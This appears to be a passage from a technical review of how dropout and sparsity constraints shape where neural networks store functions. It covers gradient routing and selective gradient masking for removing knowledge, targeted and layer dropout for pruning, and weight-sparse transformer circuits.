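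Researchers trained a small model on children's stories and used gradient routing to confine what it learned from stories about forests or trees to extra neurons. They then deleted these neurons and retrained the model on 64 such stories. When every forest story was labelled, the removal withstood retraining no better than a standard unlearning method, after allowing for the general damage done to the model. Leaving the stories out of training was more robust than either method. Gradient routing had an advantage when some labels were missing, because what the model learned from unlabelled forest stories still went mostly into the chosen neurons, which already responded to such stories. Deleting those neurons therefore removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did.

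Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, where it only partly separated virology from general text. Deleting the chosen neurons initially raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After brief fine-tuning on general text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level for virology, compared with 0.03 for general text.

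Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called the new version selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Biology articles could update only these parts. They then measured how much fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text it would take to bring performance on biology back to the level of an ordinary model.

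| How the model lost biology | Steps to recover it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects left out | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted text. Most of the knowledge was still recoverable after RMU, whereas the masked model needed as much training to regain it as models that had never seen the biology articles needed to learn it. The place-name experiment lacked this kind of baseline. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its somewhat weaker general performance, since Shilov and colleagues found that its later recovery matched that of a less fully trained model without the biology articles. Masking also required 5% to 6% more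 computation for the same general performance. The study measured only loss, on a model that is tiny by current standards.

One step in this procedure closely resembles dropout. On a tenth of the non-biology text, Shilov and colleagues switched off all the reserved parts, so the rest of the network learned to handle that text without them. Ordinary dropout switches off random units on every kind of text, which discourages any function from relying on a particular unit. This step always switches off the same units, and only on non-biology text, so it discourages only functions other than biology from relying on them. Because biology text can update only the reserved parts, the result is dedicated units, which ordinary dropout works against in the simple theory.

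## How sparsity constraints and dropout act together

Shilov and colleagues obtained dedicated units by combining a step much like dropout with a rule about which units may learn. A more common way to limit how a network spreads its functions is a sparsity constraint, which penalizes or limits the number of weights, active units or connections. Whether such a constraint conflicts with dropout depends on what it measures and on which units dropout removes. The two may conflict because copies protect a network from dropout, while a sparsity constraint can discourage copies.

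### A cost for each copy

Under the variance penalty, every further copy of a unit helps a little, so there is no best number of copies. Adding a cost $c$ for each unit in use creates one. If $n$ equal units share an output of 1, the penalty and the cost add up to

$$\frac{1-r}{rn} + cn, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{rc}}$$

This is an illustration, not a published result, and the value of 0.04 for $c$ below is arbitrary.

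| Copies | Total at $r = 0.5$ | Total at $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The formula gives 5 copies at $r = 0.5$ and about 1.7 at $r = 0.9$, or 2 in whole units. One unit is best only if the dropout rate is below about 0.07. Because of the square root, halving the number of copies requires quadrupling the penalty per unit. The total changes little near its minimum, so a network with four or six copies would do almost as well as one with five. If the network can also produce a smaller output, as it would under dropout, the best number at $r = 0.5$ falls from 5 to 4.

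In a real network, $c$ could represent either an explicit penalty or the features that a narrow layer loses to make room for copies, as in the toy models.

### What the constraint measures

Most penalties used in practice apply to the size of the weights, not the number of units, and this changes the result. In the same linear model with an input of 1, each of $n$ equal units has an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $u$, and contributes $ua = 1/n$. For that contribution, a penalty on both layers is smallest when both weights equal $1/\sqrt n$.

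| Penalty | One unit | Four copies | $n$ copies | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 1 | 4 | $n$ | Opposes it |
| L1: sum of the absolute weights in both layers | 2 | 4 | $2\sqrt n$ | Opposes it |
| Sum of the squared weights in both layers | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Sum of the squared outgoing weights, with incoming weights fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.25 | $1/n$ | Favours it |

The L1 penalty discourages copying less than a count penalty does. If its strength is also 0.04, the best number of copies at $r = 0.5$ is about 9 instead of 5.

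The squared penalty on both layers is ordinary weight decay. It doesn't limit copies, so adding it to dropout leaves the pressure to copy unchanged. It does discourage counterweights, because a main unit that contributes 1.2 and a counterweight that contributes −0.2 have a combined penalty of at least 2.8, compared with 2 for a single unit that contributes 1.

A squared penalty on only the outgoing weights depends on $n$ in the same way as the variance penalty, so it adds to the pressure from dropout. This holds only if the incoming weights are fixed or limited. Otherwise the network can avoid the penalty, with or without copies, by increasing the incoming weights and shrinking the outgoing ones.

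### Dropout that makes networks sparser

Dropout can also produce sparsity by itself. Srivastava and colleagues found that fewer hidden units responded strongly to any one input when a network was trained with dropout, even without a sparsity penalty. The variance penalty may explain this, because it counts every unit's contribution on every input, including contributions that other units cancel. A network can therefore lower the penalty by silencing the units that an input doesn't need. This kind of sparsity is compatible with copying, because five copies of a cat detector would all be silent on a picture of a dog.

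Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed most of a network's weights by training a separate dropout rate for each weight. Their method multiplies each weight by random noise that follows a bell curve instead of switching it on and off:

$$w_{ij} = \theta_{ij}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{\alpha_{ij}}\;\epsilon_{ij}\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{1-r_{ij}}{r_{ij}}$$

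Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the weight's average value, $\epsilon_{ij}$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the noise level, which corresponds to the factor in the variance penalty. Training adjusts both $\theta_{ij}$ and $\alpha_{ij}$. The objective rewards accurate predictions but also includes a term that favours noisy weights, which penalizes every weight that stays precise.

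In linear regression with one input, if a weight's best value is 1 without noise, its best value with noise is $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.05 at $\alpha = 20$. The variance that the weight adds also falls, from 0.25 to about 0.05. A very noisy weight therefore ends up near zero, where it adds almost no signal or noise. Molchanov and colleagues removed all weights whose noise corresponded to a dropout rate above about 0.95, and usually didn't have to retrain the network afterwards.

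A small convolutional network for MNIST kept one weight in 280, and its error fell from 0.80% to 0.75%. A fully connected network kept one in 68, and its error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%. A larger network for CIFAR-10 kept one in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%.

Dropout probably has such a different effect here because the rate is trainable rather than fixed. At a fixed rate, a network can protect a function only by spreading it out. If the network can learn the rate, it can reduce the noise on the few weights the function needs, which makes copies mostly unnecessary.

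However, Molchanov and colleagues removed weights, not neurons, and a neuron that has lost 98% of its incoming weights can still take part in several functions. For the CIFAR-10 network, they also had to start from a network already trained with ordinary dropout, because starting from random weights removed too many weights before they became useful.

In an experiment with randomly shuffled labels, networks with an ordinary dropout rate of 0.5 on their fully connected layers could still memorize the labels. Variational dropout pushed so strongly toward sparsity that training from random weights removed every weight, and the network gave the same answer for every image.

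### Uniform and aimed dropout

If some units face more dropout than others, the best arrangement changes. Let units A and B contribute $a$ and $1-a$ to an output of 1, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the value of $(1-r)/r$ for each. The variance penalty is

$$v_A\,a^2 + v_B\,(1-a)^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad a = \frac{v_B}{v_A+v_B}$$

If units A and B have equal dropout rates, each contributes half of the total. If A's rate is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, A contributes 0.9 of it. If dropout applies only to B, A contributes everything.

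Uniform dropout makes every unit dispensable because other units share its work. Dropout aimed at a chosen part makes the rest of the network independent of that part, and the units outside it can become indispensable. Shilov and colleagues used this kind of dropout to switch off the parts reserved for biology. The result also depends on the target. When Zunino and colleagues aimed dropout at the neurons that contributed most, the evidence spread over more neurons.

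*Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (Gomez, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies dropout to the units that are due to be pruned. At each training step, the method ranks the units in a layer by the size of their weights, marks a fixed fraction with the smallest weights as candidates, and drops each candidate with a fixed probability. A candidate is therefore sometimes kept, and its weights can grow if it turns out to be useful.

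One example is a network that averages the outputs of two subnetworks, each of which can produce the correct answer alone. If dropout affects only the subnetwork with the smaller weights, it disturbs the answer, and training reduces the disturbance by shrinking that subnetwork's output toward zero. Dropout targeted at small weights thus removes a redundant copy that uniform dropout would preserve.

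To test the method, they trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and pruned the channels with the smallest weights. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 10. Half of all channels were candidates for targeted dropout, which dropped half of those candidates on average, as many channels as uniform dropout at a rate of 0.25.

| Channels pruned | No dropout | Uniform dropout | Targeted dropout | L1 penalty, no dropout |
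|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 90.1 | 67.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| 20% | 80.3 | 25.1 | 91.6 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 59.9 | 13.5 | 91.3 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 10.0 | 88.4 | 26.7 |
| 60% | 10.7 | 10.0 | 26.6 | 12.1 |

With targeted dropout on half of the channels, accuracy held up until half were pruned and then collapsed, as expected if the network had become independent of only the targeted half. When Gomez and colleagues targeted three quarters of the channels at a dropout rate of 0.9, accuracy was 90.0% with 70% of all channels pruned but fell to 34.2% at 80%.

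Uniform dropout made pruning much more damaging. This may be partly because dropout evens out the importance of units, as Mianjy and colleagues proved for linear networks, so the channels with the smallest weights no longer matter much less than the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network had trained with a quarter of its channels missing at random and should have easily tolerated losing 10%. Morcos and colleagues found that fully connected networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of missing units reached the dropout rate. ResNets may behave differently because they use batch normalization. Pruning channels shifts later layers in the same direction on every image, while the effect of random dropout varies from step to step, and the averages stored during training don't correct for the constant shift. When Gomez and colleagues applied both pruning and dropout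 to individual weights, uniform dropout made almost no difference with up to 30% of the weights gone, was slightly better than no dropout between 40% and 60%, and was worse at 70% and beyond.

The advantage of targeted dropout also held in larger networks. On ImageNet, removing 20% of the channels reduced accuracy to 1.8% without dropout, 12.6% with an L1 penalty and 59.4% with targeted dropout. In an English-to-German translation transformer, removing 70% of the weights lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 26.0 to 8.9 without dropout, but only from 26.5 to 24.1 with targeted dropout.

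Sparsity methods that don't fit the pruning rule can make pruning worse. Gomez and colleagues also tried L0 regularization, which uses trainable gates to penalize the number of weights in use. After 20% of the channels in ResNet-32 were removed, accuracy was 54.6% with L0 regularization and 80.3% with ordinary training. They think L0 regularization moved the network away from an arrangement in which small weights are unimportant. Variational dropout did much better, with 86.4% accuracy at 30% pruned compared with 59.9% for ordinary training, although they describe its improvement as marginal.

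Which channels survive seems to matter little. Gomez and colleagues deleted a random 90% of a network's channels before training, then trained the rest. The resulting network reached 85.0% accuracy, only 1.5 points below a full network trained with a stronger form of targeted dropout and then pruned by 90%. Training can apparently put the classifier's functions into almost any sufficiently large set of channels, which is encouraging for methods that choose in advance where a skill will go.

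### When an importance score becomes accurate

Besides removing copies, targeted dropout helps pruning by making an easily computed measure of importance more accurate, because a network trained to work without its low-scoring units can't depend on them. The same effect appears in a study of larger parts of a network, called experts, where the score was misleading without dropout.

In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) built networks with three layers. Each layer contained three experts: two recurrent networks, one with 16 neurons and one with 32, and a connection that passed its input on unchanged. A router gave the experts weights that added up to 1, and the layer's output was the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. The networks learned 82 short tasks modelled on psychology experiments, such as reporting a signal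 after a delay.

Cook and colleagues added a penalty for using large experts, $\sum_j w_j s_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the weight of expert $j$ and $s_j$ its number of neurons. If the weights are 0.31 for the direct connection, 0.43 for the 16-neuron expert and 0.26 for the 32-neuron expert, the penalty is $0.43\times 16^2 + 0.26\times 32^2 = 376$. They reduced the penalty for tasks that the network couldn't yet do. The penalty made training runs more similar in how they used the experts for each task, raising the average correlation between runs from 0.03 to 0.71.

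The penalty didn't make low-weight experts dispensable. In networks trained without dropout on experts, blocking every expert with a routing weight below 0.025 reduced average accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4% (15.1% in a figure caption). Cook and colleagues describe these experts as contributing at most 2.5% of a layer's output, but that is true only if all experts produce outputs of similar size. An expert with a small weight can contribute more if its output is large, and the penalty doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the weights.

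Their remedy was to drop low-weight experts during training. The dropout rate for expert $j$ was

$$1-r_j = \beta\left(1-\frac{w_j}{0.1}\right) \quad\text{if } w_j < 0.1, \qquad\text{and 0 otherwise}$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, an expert with a weight of 0.025 was dropped 60% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.1 or more was never dropped. With this expert dropout, blocking the low-weight experts lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points (from 85.8% to 74.4% according to the paper's text, or from 86.5% to 77.7% according to the caption). Without it, the loss was 82 or 83 points.

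Cook and colleagues call the effect of expert dropout on performance relatively minor, but the networks trained with it, though more robust, were about 12 points less accurate when intact. The correlation between training runs also fell from 0.71 to 0.51. It is unclear whether the networks without expert dropout had the routing penalty, because Cook and colleagues call them baseline models, a name they use elsewhere for networks without that penalty.

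The full method, which combines the penalty with expert dropout, also made some functions separable. Removing the largest expert in every layer left accuracy high on the easiest tasks but sharply reduced it on difficult ones. In networks with neither, the same removal reduced accuracy on all tasks to near chance. The loss under the full method is more selective than the loss from most single-unit ablations, but it separates easy tasks from hard ones and doesn't isolate any one skill.

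### Skipping whole layers

Cook and colleagues trained small networks, but layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random, has been tested in language models with billions of parameters. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,400 training runs on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters, although its introduction gives the maximum as 3.9 billion.

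The best recipe never skipped the first layer and skipped later layers more often. The dropout rate also declined to zero over the course of training. For layer $\ell$ of $L$, counting from 0, at step $t$ of $T$, it was

$$p_{\max}\cdot\frac{\ell}{L-1}\cdot\left(1-\frac{t}{T-1}\right)$$

This averages $p_{\max}/4$ over all layers and steps, which is also the share of computation saved, because skipped layers don't run. The table gives each model's loss on new text, with all layers in place and with some skipped.

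| Model | $p_{\max}$ | Computation saved | All layers | Every other layer skipped | Last quarter skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 0 | None | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8B | 0.6 | 15% | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9B | 0 | None | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
| 3.9B | 0.8 | 20% | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |
| 8.2B | 0.99 | 25% | 1.663 | 1.991 | 1.777 |

Elhoushi and colleagues report savings of up to 25%, but that figure comes from their 8.2-billion-parameter run, which has no matching run without dropout. Where a direct comparison exists, the savings are 15% with a slightly lower loss and 20% with a slightly higher loss. Liu and colleagues found that dropping individual activations made language models worse. The two sets of results are compatible because Elhoushi and colleagues studied dropping only whole layers, and in their smaller models a constant dropout rate of 0.1 on every layer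 also raised the loss.

Without dropout, skipping every other layer of the 3.9-billion-parameter model raised its loss from 1.7 to 6.4, which is like going from choosing among 6 equally likely tokens to choosing among 630. McGrath and colleagues found that self-repair can restore much of what a model loses when a single layer is removed. But it is clearly not enough when half the layers are missing.

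Layer dropout made models robust specifically to losing the layers that had been dropped during training. Models trained with dropout on every other layer tolerated the loss of alternating layers best, but did no better than ordinary models when the last layers were missing. Models trained with more dropout on later layers did well without their last layers and less well without alternating ones. This fits the distinction between uniform and aimed dropout. Elhoushi and colleagues also found that the robustness remained in models whose dropout rate had fallen to zero by the end of training. A model trained without dropout in the late stages may therefore still have the redundancy that dropout creates.

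Layer dropout doesn't determine how functions are arranged inside a layer, so a skill could still depend on a single attention head in an early layer that was rarely skipped during training. Elhoushi and colleagues leave dropout on heads and neurons for later work.

### Removing functions from sparse networks

If a sparsity constraint limits copies of a function, it should also make that function easier to remove afterwards. Some of the evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without those examples. Faster methods approximate this by adjusting the existing model.

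*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports from both theory and experiments that removing weights brings approximate unlearning closer to exact unlearning. One plausible reason is that fewer weights leave fewer places where the influence of the unlearned examples can remain. The paper proposes either pruning the model before unlearning or encouraging sparsity during unlearning. The pruning removes weights that matter little overall, and a separate method then does the unlearning, whereas selective pruning targets the unwanted material.

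*The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) treats a pruned model as its remaining weights plus a mask that records which weights were kept. If a model is pruned before unlearning and the examples to be forgotten influenced the choice of mask, adjusting the remaining weights doesn't remove that influence.

Even a sparse network can use the same weights for several functions. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that work such as Jia and colleagues' doesn't establish when pruning spares the functions that should remain. They argue that if the same parameters encode several behaviours, no unlearning method can reliably isolate one, so the architecture has to keep those behaviours separate during training.

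They study bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input. The strength of each pairwise interaction between inputs can be collected in a matrix, and this matrix splits into perpendicular components. If $c_i$ is the current strength of component $i$ and $s_i$ its target, then under idealized training

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2+b_i^2)(c_i-s_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the layer's two sets of weights represent the component. The strength of one component changes only with its own error, so further training could reduce it to zero without disturbing the others. But the components are directions and not neurons. A component may be spread over every neuron in the layer, in which case unlearning could remove it cleanly and pruning neurons could not.

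The best evidence that sparsity makes functions more compact comes from language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each of several simple tasks. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the parts in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, so the rest of the network couldn't make up for the loss, as it might have if it contained backup units. Forcing more weights to zero also made activity in the residual stream sparser, without a separate penalty on activity.

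Removing a skill by pruning requires that few units carry it and that those units carry little else. Small circuits meet the first condition, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some indirect support for the second. The study tested single weights in a weight-sparse model trained on code, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in a small dense Pythia model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, compared with far fewer in the dense models. This suggests that fewer weights in the sparse models have several unrelated jobs. However, the study didn't measure how removing a circuit affects other tasks, and a weight with one clear job can still serve many tasks.

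The per-unit penalty calculation predicts that dropout on units would make these circuits larger again, because the network would use some of its limited weights for copies. With $c = 0.04$, a dropout rate of 0.1 is enough to make two copies better than one. Researchers could test this by training weight-sparse transformers at several dropout rates, measuring circuit size, and checking how much ablating the circuit for one task reduces performance on the others.
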